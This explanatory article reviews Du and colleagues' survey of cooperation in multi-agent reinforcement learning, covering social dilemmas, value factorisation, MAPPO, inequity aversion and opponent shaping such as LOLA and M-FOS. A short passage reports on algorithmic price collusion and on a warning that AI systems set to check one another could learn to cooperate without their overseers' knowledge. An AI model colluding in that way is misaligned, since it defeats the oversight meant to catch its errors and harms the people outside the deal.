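# "A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning" (Du, Leibo, Islam, Willis and Sunehag, 2023)

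## The survey and the games it studies

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* surveys research on how computer programs that learn from experience can come to work together. Yali Du, Usman Islam and Richard Willis of King's College London wrote it with Joel Z. Leibo and Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind, and posted it as a preprint in December 2023. They aimed to explain the field's concepts, problem settings and algorithms, review recent progress and point to open questions. The two main parts cover teams, whose members all receive the same reward, and agents whose interests partly conflict. The survey appears to have stayed a preprint, since three of its authors still cited it as one in May 2026, in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, by Willis, Zhao and colleagues.

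Earlier surveys tended to cover only teams. A well-known 2005 survey by Liviu Panait and Sean Luke dealt mostly with agents that had purely common interests, as Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) noted in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Du and colleagues give conflicting interests at least as much space as common ones.

The authors helped to build the field they survey. Sunehag led early work on value decomposition, which splits a team's expected reward into one part per member. Leibo led the 2017 work that defined sequential social dilemmas, the games that the survey's second half focuses on. Du, who according to King's College London heads its Distributed AI Research Group, has worked on intrinsic rewards, which a program learns to add to the game's own rewards. Willis has worked on arrangements in which players give part of their reward to one another. This experience makes the survey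 well informed, but it also means that the authors rely on their own group's definitions, one of which has contained an error since 2018.

### Learning from reward, alone and in company

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts it shifts towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate reward of the same size.

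Many methods use a Q-function, which gives the expected total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. In Q-learning, the agent starts with guesses and corrects them as it goes. Suppose it values an action at 4, takes it, receives a reward of 1, and lands in a situation whose best action it values at 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value calculated from this experience is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The agent then moves its estimate a small part of the way toward 5.5, say a tenth, from 4 to 4.15. Other methods adjust the policy directly, making actions that turned out well more likely.

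Q-learning provably converges on the correct values for a single agent in a finite world, under certain conditions on the size of the corrections. The proof assumes that the world's rules stay fixed, but when there are several learners, the rules appear to each of them to change.

The standard model for several learners is the Markov game. It consists of

- a set of states the world can be in;
- a set of actions for each of N agents;
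- a rule giving the probability of each next state, from the current state and the actions of all agents together;
- a reward function for each agent, which also depends on the state and on everyone's actions;
- a discount factor.

In most of the games below, each agent sees only part of the state.

The reward functions determine the type of game. If all agents have the same reward function, they are a team. If the rewards always sum to zero, one side's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. Games in between are mixed-motive, meaning the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

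Du and colleagues illustrate the difference with football. Players who care only about winning form a team, and a player can trust a teammate to pass whenever a pass makes a goal more likely. If each player is also paid a bonus for every goal they score, everyone still wants to win, but each would also like to be the one who scores, so a teammate with a poor angle may shoot instead of passing. The game is now mixed-motive, though the bonus is still roughly aligned with the team's interest. Then the opposing team's manager offers a far larger sum to the first player to score an own goal. Each player's financial incentive now works directly against the team, and knowing the best team strategy no longer helps, because everyone has a reason to depart from it.

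Two difficulties affect both team and mixed-motive games. The first is non-stationarity, which means that whenever one agent improves its policy, it changes the environment for the others learning in it. A striker who has learned where a winger's crosses land has to relearn this when the winger starts hitting better crosses. The second is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has eight actions, two agents have 64 combinations, five have 32,768 and ten have more than a billion.

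Reducing one of these difficulties can worsen the other. A learner that models everyone's actions together avoids much of the non-stationarity but faces the explosion in possible joint actions. Agents that learn separately avoid that explosion, but each has to adapt to others whose behavior keeps changing. Teams also face the problem of credit assignment, because one shared reward does not reveal who earned it. Du and colleagues also cite an argument by Leibo and others that growing populations can help, by pushing agents out of mediocre habits that they would otherwise have no reason to leave.

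### Greed and fear

A social dilemma is a game in which all players do better if they all cooperate, but each has a reason to defect. In the simplest version, two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting, which gives four possible payoffs. Each player gets R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Du and colleagues list the following conditions for a social dilemma, checked here on a common version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

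| Condition | Meaning | R = 3, P = 1, T = 5, S = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| R > P | Cooperating together beats defecting together | 3 > 1 |
| R > S | Cooperating together beats cooperating alone | 3 > 0 |
| 2R > T + S | Cooperating together beats taking turns to exploit each other | 6 > 5 |
| T > R (greed) | Exploiting a cooperator beats cooperating with one | 5 > 3 |
| P > S (fear) | Defecting together beats being exploited | 1 > 0 |

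A game must meet the first three conditions and at least one of greed and fear. The third condition matters when the game repeats. If T were 7, two players who took turns exploiting each other would each average 3.5 a round, so steady cooperation would no longer be the best joint plan.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives examples of games with only one of them. In its version of Chicken, R is 3, T is 4, S is 1 and P is 0. Greed is present because T is greater than R, but fear is absent because a player facing a defector does better to cooperate. In its Stag Hunt, R is 4, T is 3, S is 0 and P is 1, so a player has reason to defect only if they doubt that the other will cooperate. Reassurance can therefore be enough to overcome fear, but it is useless against greed and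 may even help the exploiter.

### From single moves to policies

Leibo and colleagues objected that these matrix games treat cooperation as a single action. Real dilemmas unfold over time, and people can cooperate to different degrees. Each side can see some of what the other has begun to do, but rarely the whole situation. Most importantly, someone who has decided to cooperate must still learn how, which may be harder or easier than learning to defect.

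Researchers therefore applied the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to policies instead of individual moves. A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game together with a set of policies that count as cooperative and another set that count as defecting. To find R, P, T and S, researchers let policies from the two sets play each other many times and average the long-run rewards. If the averages satisfy the conditions in the table, the game is a sequential social dilemma. The result depends on the chosen policies as well as the game, so the same game might not qualify with other policies.

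In their Gathering game, two agents move about a grid collecting apples, each worth a reward of 1. An apple grows back after a set delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits take the rival out of the game for a set time. Hitting the rival earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and training ran for 40 million steps. The agents learned independently, each with a Q-function represented by a small neural network, by default two layers of 32 units.

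Leibo and colleagues varied how fast apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit. The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or removals were long, and mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful or removals were short. The team then treated the peaceful policies as cooperators and the aggressive ones as defectors, and matched them against each other at each setting. Most of the settings that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

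In a companion game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if both are near at the capture. Like Gathering, it produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, along with cases of Chicken and Stag Hunt. Larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Payoff tables alone could miss this difference, because the same model could fit both games. Leibo and colleagues explain that defecting is harder to learn in Gathering, since aiming a beam at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, while cooperating is harder to learn in Wolfpack, since the wolves must hunt together.

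This is the best argument for the sequential model, because no adjustment of the four payoffs would reproduce it. It is also a reason to use the word "cooperative" with some care. The researchers classed agents by how often they fired, and an agent that rarely fired in Gathering may never have learned to aim.

In both games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily. In Gathering, this is probably because the gain from removing a rival arrives late. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites later work in which caring more about the future improved cooperation. The two findings are compatible if patience favours whichever behaviour is rewarded later, but they show that making agents more patient does not always improve cooperation.

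### More than two players

A payoff table becomes unwieldy with many players, so Du and colleagues use the Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It shows what one player would earn by cooperating and by defecting, for each possible number of other players who cooperate.

In a simple example of a public goods game, four players each hold one unit. Cooperators put their unit into a pot, which is doubled and shared equally among all four players. Defectors keep their unit and still get a share of the pot. Each player ends up with 2 units if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. A lone defector ends up with 2.5, and a lone cooperator with 0.5.

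| Others who cooperate | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Whatever the others do, a player earns 0.5 more by defecting. Defecting also lowers the payoff of each of the other three by 0.5, so the group's total falls by 1. The diagram also shows how many players must cooperate for each cooperator to earn more than under universal defection, a number that Du and colleagues call the minimum viable coalition size. It is three here, because two cooperators earn 1 each, the same as under universal defection, while three earn 1.5 each.

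The formal definition for N players comes almost word for word from Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Write R_c(i) for the average payoff of the cooperators when i players cooperate, and R_d(i) for that of the defectors. The definition requires that

- R_c(N) > R_d(0): mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- R_c(N) > R_c(0): mutual cooperation beats being exploited;
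- R_d(i) > R_c(i) for small i (fear), for large i (greed), or both.

The second line mistakenly uses R_c(0), the payoff of cooperators when there are none. The exploited player is a lone cooperator, whose payoff is R_c(1), or 0.5 in the example. Du and colleagues copied the mistake from the 2018 paper, and Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated it in *SocialJax*, a suite of fast test games that Willis, Leibo and Du helped to build.

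The third line has a more serious fault of the same kind. It compares cooperators and defectors within one group, but a player choosing what to do compares R_d(i) with R_c(i + 1), because cooperating adds one to the number of cooperators. If the pot in the example grew sixfold instead of twofold, each unit put in would return 1.5 to the player who contributed it, so everyone would want to contribute and there would be no dilemma. Defectors in a mixed group would still earn 1 more than cooperators, and the game would pass all three tests as written (with R_c(1) in the second). Comparing R_d(i) with R_c(i + 1) fixes this, and with two players it reduces to T > R and P > S.

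In practice the fault probably does little harm, because the Schelling diagram compares the right payoffs and researchers look at the diagram. Hughes and colleagues drew diagrams for two five-player games that recur throughout the survey. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer apples remain nearby, and never if a whole patch is stripped. Nobody can work out the cooperative and defecting policies for such games on paper, so the researchers induced them by altering the environment. For instance, they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small share in the group's reward. Both games proved to be social dilemmas, though as with two players, the finding holds for the policies that the researchers induced.

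The definition for many players has no counterpart to the condition 2R > T + S, so full cooperation need not be the best outcome for the group. In Cleanup, for example, if everyone cleaned all the time, nobody would pick apples. Players in such games have to divide the work as well as resist the temptation to defect.

### The agenda behind the survey

Du and colleagues place their work within "Cooperative AI", a field that Dafoe, Leibo and colleagues proposed in 2020. The field aims to use AI research to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. The proposal takes each party's preferences as given. Aligning a machine's preferences with its owner's is a separate problem, and solving it does not prevent conflict between machines with different owners.

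Part of the case was that researchers had focused too much on pure conflict. AI's famous successes in games, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, came in contests whose rules make cooperation impossible. Dafoe and colleagues counted citations and found that when machine learning and reinforcement learning papers cited multi-agent work, around 10–15% of those citations were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

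The agenda lists four capabilities that cooperation needs, using self-driving cars as an example. A car needs understanding to tell that a pedestrian looking at a phone has not seen it. It needs communication to warn the cars behind it of debris on the road. It needs commitment when crossing several lanes, because another driver may make room only if the car will keep moving and not stay in the gap. Traffic also needs institutions, such as well-designed congestion charges.

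The survey covers this agenda unevenly. It handles the mix of common and conflicting interests well, and its second half is largely about mixed motives, which the agenda said needed more work. It covers understanding through methods that model other agents or prepare for unfamiliar ones, and commitment through methods that let agents make binding contracts. Communication has its own section, but under teams, where agents have no reason to lie. Dafoe and colleagues thought the harder problem was telling honest messages from deceptive ones. The survey's discussion of institutions is mostly about informal ones such as reputation and norms. It barely mentions voting and auctions, which the agenda discusses at some length, or cooperation among humans with AI as a tool. Du and colleagues cite the agenda only twice, both times in passing, so they may not have meant to cover all of it.

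Hammond and colleagues, who include Leibo, argue that when private, self-interested parties build agents independently, a remedy is unlikely to help if it requires all the agents to use the same learning algorithm or changes the agents' objectives. Many of the survey's remedies for mixed-motive games do one or the other.

The survey's largest omission is cooperation that does harm. Dafoe and colleagues discussed it in a section on exclusion and collusion, asking when greater skill at cooperating leaves society worse off. They guessed that large and widely shared gains in that skill do more good than harm, partly because cooperation by definition benefits those who take part. Hammond and colleagues made collusion one of three basic ways in which groups of AI systems can fail. The other two are miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict, where agents with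 different goals fail to cooperate. The two halves of the survey closely match miscoordination and conflict, but nothing in it matches collusion.

The survey's framework provides no way to distinguish a cartel from successful cooperation, so the gap is more than a missing chapter. Suppose two petrol stations both profit if they keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other, and a price war hurts them both. With suitable profits this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which "cooperating" means overcharging drivers. The field's usual measure is collective return, the sum of all agents' rewards over an episode, which leaves out the drivers because they are not among the agents. Hammond and colleagues report a real case of this kind. Pricing algorithms spread among German petrol stations from 2017, and in local markets with two competitors, adopting them raised margins over wholesale prices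 by 28%. They also warn that several proposals for controlling advanced AI, in which one system checks or argues against another, may fail if the two learn to cooperate without their overseers' knowledge.

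## Learning as a team from one shared reward

Credit assignment is hard in a team because a shared reward also goes to agents that contributed nothing. Suppose two football players learn by trial and error, and each receives a reward of 1 whenever their team scores. If one scores while the other stands still, the learning rule makes the second player more likely to stand still again. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, called this a spurious reward. They used the term "lazy agent" for a slightly different problem, in which one player has become the better scorer, so the team does worse whenever the weaker player shoots, and the weaker player learns to stop trying.

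Du and colleagues treat the two problems as one, attributing laziness to agents that cannot tell what they contributed. But the problems need different remedies. An agent that is rewarded for a teammate's goal needs more accurate credit. The weaker striker may already get accurate credit, since its shots do hurt the team, but it needs practice.

### Training together, acting alone

The simplest approach is independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Because the teammates are also learning, that environment is non-stationary, and Q-learning loses its guarantee of convergence. Sunehag and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Claus and Boutilier, who found that independent Q-learners cannot distinguish a teammate's exploration from randomness in the environment. These learners failed even in a one-move game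 with two players and three actions each.

The opposite approach treats the team as a single agent that picks everyone's actions at once, so the number of possible joint actions grows very quickly as players are added. Sunehag and colleagues found that this approach consistently failed on fairly simple tasks, even with only two players. In one experiment, one player did all the work and the other became lazy.

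Most of the team methods in the survey use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm can use the full state and every agent's observations and actions. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations alone. This works because only the parts of the system that evaluate actions use the extra information, and the agents don't need those parts after training. The drawback is that training the team requires access to all this information, which Du and colleagues note is rarely possible without a simulator.

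### COMA: credit by comparison

COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, compares what an agent did with what else it might have done. In the version that Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced, each agent's policy uses only that agent's observations. All the policies learn from one central critic, a neural network that estimates the Q-function from the full state and everyone's actions. For each agent, the algorithm

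1. estimates the value of the joint action that the team took;
2. keeps the teammates' actions fixed and estimates the value for every action the agent could have taken;
3. averages these values, weighting each by how likely the agent was to choose that action, to get a baseline;
4. subtracts the baseline from the value in step 1 to get the agent's advantage, then makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

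In symbols, agent i's advantage is

A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ_b π_i(b) Q(s, (b, a_−i)),

where s is the state, a is the joint action, a_−i is the teammates' part of it, and π_i(b) is the probability that agent i chooses action b.

Suppose that, given what the teammate is doing, the team's reward is 10 if the agent helps and 8 if it idles, and the agent does each half the time. The baseline is the average, 9, so helping scores +1 and idling scores −1. Without a baseline, both actions would have positive scores.

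A more common baseline is the average value of the state, which also averages over the teammate's actions. Suppose the teammate blunders half the time, and when it does, helping is worth 4 and idling is worth 2. The state is worth 6 on average.

| Agent | Teammate | Value | Advantage over the state's average | COMA's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Plays well | 10 | +4 | +1 |
| Idles | Plays well | 8 | +2 | −1 |
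| Helps | Blunders | 4 | −2 | +1 |
| Idles | Blunders | 2 | −4 | −1 |

With the common baseline, the agent gets +2 for idling while its teammate plays well and −2 for helping while its teammate blunders. Over many attempts these errors cancel out, and helping averages +1 and idling −1, as in COMA. COMA's baseline therefore removes noise without changing the average direction of learning. Foerster and colleagues proved that the baseline leaves this direction unchanged in general, because an agent's baseline does not depend on the action it took. Like other policy gradient methods, COMA is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

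Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit against the game's built-in program. With five marines a side, COMA won 81% of games on average, while two kinds of independent learner won 58% and 63%. A version with the central critic and the common baseline won 71%. About half of COMA's gain over the independent learners may have come from its own baseline, but the margins of error (5 points for COMA and 9 for the other version) leave this uncertain. In a battle where each side had two types of unit, COMA won 47%, less than the 63% won by a simple hand-written rule.

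LIIR, an earlier method by Du, instead learns an extra reward for each agent and tunes these rewards so that pursuing them also raises the team's real reward.

### Splitting the team's value: VDN and QMIX

Value factorisation gives each agent its own value function and combines these into a value estimate for the team. The combination must satisfy a condition called individual-global-max, which requires that when each agent picks the action it values most, those actions form the team's best joint action. The agents can then act separately without searching through all the joint actions.

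VDN, Sunehag and colleagues' method, adds up the agents' individual values. The algorithm corrects the sum using the shared reward and passes the correction back into each agent's network, so no agent needs a reward of its own. In a game called Fetch, the team earned 3 points when a player picked up an object and 5 when a player delivered it. After training, each agent's value rose before its own deliveries, even though the team's reward was the same whichever player made the delivery.

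VDN did much better than independent and fully centralised learners across seven tasks, but it was not enough on its own to prevent lazy agents. They still appeared on a Fetch map with one narrow corridor when VDN agents had separate networks. Agents that shared network weights and received their role as an input learned the task perfectly. Sharing weights plausibly helps because an agent that gets less practice also learns from the other agent's experience.

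A sum cannot express that two actions are worth more together than separately. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) replaced the sum with a small neural network whose weights cannot be negative, so the team's value never falls when an agent's own value rises, which is enough to satisfy the condition. The full state determines the weights, so the values can combine differently in different situations.

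Rashid and colleagues illustrated QMIX's advantage over VDN with a two-step game. In the first step, one agent chooses which of two games both agents play next. One game always pays 7. The other pays 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. If the agents try all combinations equally often, the best-fitting sum of their individual values for the second game gives only 6.5 for the outcome that pays 8. VDN learned a value of 6.51 and took the safe 7, while QMIX learned the right values and got 8. They also found that QMIX matched or beat VDN in each of six StarCraft battles, with the largest leads where the units were of different types.

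### A game that defeats both

In *QTRAN*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2019) devised a game that neither method can handle. Two agents each choose one of three actions. The team gets 8 if both choose action 1, −12 if exactly one does, and 0 otherwise. The agents chose at random throughout training, so that the results would depend only on how well each method could represent the game. The table compares the values that the methods learned with the sum that fits the payoffs best.

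| Joint choice | Payoff | Best possible sum | VDN learned | QMIX learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose 1 | 8 | −6.2 | −5.4 | −8.1 |
| Exactly one chooses 1 | −12 | −4.9 | −4.7 to −3.9 | −8.1 |
| Neither chooses 1 | 0 | −3.6 | −3.6 to −3.0 | about 0 |

A teammate who acts at random chooses action 1 a third of the time. The average reward for action 1 is then (8 − 12 − 12)/3, or about −5.3, compared with −4 for each of the others. A sum can reflect only these averages, so action 1 looks worse and the team gets 0 instead of 8. Action 1 would look better if the teammate chose it more than 37.5% of the time. Agents that start at random are just below that threshold, and as each chooses action 1 less often, action 1 becomes a worse choice for the other.

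QMIX cannot represent this game exactly either. The way it combines the agents' values requires each agent to rank its actions in the same order whatever the teammate does, but here action 1 is best if the teammate also chooses it and worst otherwise. QMIX estimated a value of about −8 for all five combinations of actions that include action 1, which is their average payoff, and its agents also ended up with a payoff of 0.

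The restriction on how values combine, which Son and colleagues blame, is only part of the explanation. QMIX could also have represented values of 8 when both agents choose action 1 and −6 otherwise. Those values would have led the team to the right choice, and their squared errors add up to 288, compared with about 320 for the values QMIX learned. So QMIX got stuck on a worse fit than one it could represent. Researchers were still working on this problem in 2026, in papers such as *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

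QTRAN, Son and colleagues' method, learns an unrestricted estimate of the team's value alongside a sum of individual values. The sum must match the estimate at the joint action the agents prefer, apart from a correction for what they cannot observe. For other joint actions, the sum may be higher than the estimate but not lower. In this game, the sum was far too high for the combinations with a reward of −12, but it was highest when both agents chose action 1, so the team received the reward of 8.

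According to Du and colleagues, QPLEX can represent the payoffs exactly. It measures how far each agent's action falls short of that agent's best one, multiplies each shortfall by a positive weight that can depend on everyone's actions, and subtracts the results from the value of the best joint action. In this game, that value is 8, and we can set the shortfall to 1 for actions 2 and 3. If one agent departs from action 1, a weight of 20 gives 8 − 20 = −12. If both do, weights of 4 each give 8 − 4 − 4 = 0.

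### MAPPO

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard single-agent method that changes a policy in small, limited steps. MAPPO applies it to teams by training each policy with a critic that has information about the whole team. IPPO, the independent version, gives the critic only the agent's own observations. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, found that PPO usually did as well as QMIX or better from a similar amount of experience, although many researchers had believed it needed too much experience to be useful for teams. MAPPO and QMIX were close on most of the 23 StarCraft maps, but on one of the hardest, MAPPO won 88% of games and QMIX won 9%.

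IPPO won 84% on that same map. This seems to contradict the case against independent learning only partly, because the agents shared one set of network weights and so did not learn entirely separately. Yu and colleagues also suggest that PPO's small steps help by making each agent's teammates change more slowly. Central information mattered more in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.0 points out of 25 and IPPO 20.8.

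MAPPO does not require agents to share policy parameters, although Du and colleagues state that it does and present a later method, HAPPO, as overcoming this limitation. Yu and colleagues shared parameters where the agents had the same kinds of observations and actions, but trained separate policies for a task with a speaker and a listener. They also wrote that each agent can have its own networks. MAPPO's critic takes the state as input, whereas Du and colleagues describe it as taking all the agents' actions.

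### Learning to communicate

Agents can also learn to send each other messages while they act, which partly relaxes decentralised execution. The methods that Du and colleagues list differ mainly in who communicates with whom, and when. CommNet averages the messages that agents send. In IC3Net and SchedNet, agents learn when to communicate, and other methods let agents communicate only with their neighbours in a network, such as a grid of traffic lights. Sunehag and colleagues found that sharing information gave agents more to process but could be very useful, as in a game where one player had to clear a path for a teammate who scored ten times as much per apple. The survey's table of algorithms uses the name MA2C for a method by Iqbal and Sha without communication, but its section on communication uses the same name for a method by Chu and others in which neighbours communicate.

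### How the methods now compare

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from StarCraft battles against the built-in program, which turned out to be a weak test. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Ellis and others that QMIX and MAPPO did about as well when each agent could observe only its own identity and the time. Agents could apparently win by memorising a sequence of moves.

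Li and colleagues therefore made eight algorithms fight each other in seven evenly matched battles. QMIX, VDN and QPLEX improved steadily and ended close to the overall leader, DOP, a policy-based method. DOP led for most of the training in four battles, and QMIX did in two. Policy-based methods did better in the harder battles, though their results were less stable. QTRAN fell behind the other value-based methods, even though it can represent more games than VDN or QMIX. Li and colleagues did not test MAPPO.

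*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven algorithms, including QMIX, QPLEX and MAPPO, on tasks without opponents, such as moving shelves in a warehouse or cooking in a cramped kitchen. It found that many methods that led in StarCraft and simulated football may do worse on these tasks than standard methods, so success in those games is a poor guide to other kinds of teamwork. The older methods are still used for comparison. *Coordination Matters* (2026), for example, tests VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, MAPPO, IPPO and independent Q-learning.

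## Four ways to get self-interested agents to cooperate

Team methods help agents that already have the same goal. When agents have separate rewards, better credit assignment only makes each agent better at pursuing its own, which in a social dilemma means defecting. Du and colleagues group the remedies into four families: giving agents preferences about one another's rewards, having them influence what others will do, relying on norms and reputation, and letting agents make binding agreements. The Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for an exploiter and 0 for the victim) shows how each remedy changes the incentives.

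### Preferences about others

Hughes and colleagues adapted a model of human fairness that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. It subtracts two penalties from an agent's reward:

U_i = r_i − α/(N−1) Σ_j max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N−1) Σ_j max(r_i − r_j, 0).

The first penalty, which Hughes and colleagues call envy, has weight α and applies when others earn more than the agent. The second, guilt, has weight β and applies when others earn less. The formula compares the agent with each other agent separately, not with the group's average as Du and colleagues write, so an agent that earns more than some and less than others receives both penalties.

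In the Prisoner's Dilemma, exploiting a cooperator puts a player 5 ahead, so it is now worth 5 − 5β. With a guilt weight β of 0.4, this is 3, no more than cooperating yields, so greed disappears. Fear remains, because cooperating with a defector gives 0 − 5α, while defecting gives 1. Envy increases the fear by lowering the exploited player's payoff, which is −2 when α is 0.4. Two guilty players can therefore settle on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and a guilty player does best to defect against a selfish one.

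In games that unfold over time, agents rarely earn rewards at the same moment. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals in which old rewards gradually fade, and let every agent see everyone's total. Their strongest results came with α at 5 and β, the guilt weight, at 0.05. Even a guilt weight this small can matter, because an apple stays in the running total for many steps and adds to the penalty at each one. If the total faded by 5% a step, one apple would count about twenty times, and a weight of 0.05 could cancel its whole value.

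Guilt and envy worked in different games. In Cleanup, ordinary learners failed to clear enough waste for apples to grow, but in groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned and the group collected many apples. Envy did not help. In Harvest, where the danger is picking too many apples, guilt helped only a little, while one envious agent among five was enough to sustain the orchard. It did this by fining the others. Each fine took 1 reward from the envious agent and 50 from its target, and the group lost a great deal of reward this way.

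Hughes and colleagues explain that cleaning quickly reduces guilt because it produces apples for others, while fines discourage overpicking as it happens. The benefit disappeared when they delayed the penalties, which supports their view that the penalties work as an early warning of harm that would otherwise show up much later.

All of this assumes that a designer can set the agents' preferences. Guilt also has to be widespread, and Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable". A company would have little reason to make its agents feel guilty when they deal with a rival's agents.

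A simpler preference, usually called altruism, mixes an agent's own reward with the group's average. Du and colleagues describe it correctly in words, but their formula, which they credit to Chen and Kempe (2008), divides by the number of agents twice, because its welfare term is already an average. The second division is probably left over from a version that used the group's total. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a weight of 0.8 on the average is enough to make cooperation a best reply to either move, but the printed formula requires about 0.89. With ten agents, it shrinks the group term to a tenth of its correct size.

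Social value orientation gives each agent a target ratio between the others' average reward and its own, and penalises the agent for departing from it. The target is expressed as an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic). In a remake of Cleanup, Guo and colleagues found returns of about 0 at 0°, 51 at 45° and 1,411 at 90°.

### Influence on others

Reciprocity makes cooperation conditional on what the other player does. Its best-known form is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, while a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5 and 0 in turn. Steady cooperation earns more than either strategy if the discount factor is above two thirds.

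In sequential games, moves aren't labelled as cooperative or selfish, so an agent can't simply copy its partner's last move. Several methods that Du and colleagues review instead train one cooperative policy and one selfish policy, and switch between them according to how the partner behaves. Some of these methods use a classifier to judge the partner's behaviour, while others use the agent's own rewards. Another method trains imitators to match a partner's "niceness", meaning how much the partner's actions raise or lower the imitator's expected reward.

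Opponent shaping aims at what the other agent learns. (In their table of methods, Du and colleagues describe this whole family as influencing "fixed co-players", which fits reciprocity but not shaping.) The first such method was LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness, which a team led by Jakob Foerster published in 2018. An ordinary or "naive" learner adjusts its policy parameters θ₁ to raise its own value V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the other agent's parameters θ₂ as fixed. LOLA instead raises its value after the other agent's next learning step:

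V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂

and η is the size of that step. For a small step, this is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

Agent 1 can affect the second term by changing the other's step. This adds a correction to the naive learner's update, written here for one parameter each:

η · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂) · (∂V₁/∂θ₂).

The middle factor measures how much a change in agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns, and the last measures how much agent 1 gains if agent 2's policy shifts.

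In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each parameter is a player's probability of cooperating, the correction would make LOLA move towards defection faster than a naive learner. Agent 1 gains between 3 and 4 from the other's cooperation, so the last factor is positive. But the middle factor is 3 − 0 − 5 + 1 = −1, because the other player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and only 1 by defecting against a defector. The more agent 1 cooperates, the faster the other learns to defect, so the correction lowers agent 1's probability of cooperating.

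Repeating the game changes this, because agent 1 can then base its moves on the other agent's earlier moves. If agent 1 copies the other agent's last move, the other agent earns an average of 1 + 3p − p² per round, where p is the fraction of rounds in which it cooperates. This average rises from 1 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, so a naive learner facing a copier learns to cooperate.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) ran LOLA against other learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. The table also includes M-FOS, the method the paper introduces.

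| Pairing | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Two LOLA agents thus came close to full cooperation, while two naive learners ended up defecting. But LOLA looks only a step or so ahead, and it has to differentiate through the other agent's learning rule, so it needs that agent's parameters or an estimate of them from its past moves. LOLA also assumes that the other agent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. In a game of Chicken where a crash gives each driver −100, two LOLA agents averaged about −86, because each kept driving straight to teach the other to swerve.

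M-FOS drops these assumptions by treating the other agent's learning as a larger game. Each move in this larger game is a choice of policy for a whole episode of the ordinary game, and each reward is the score from that episode. The other agent updates its policy between episodes, so standard reinforcement learning can find out by trial and error how each choice affects what the other agent does next, without a model of how that agent learns. Against a naive learner, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the other agent was cooperating enough, then alternated between extortion and defection.

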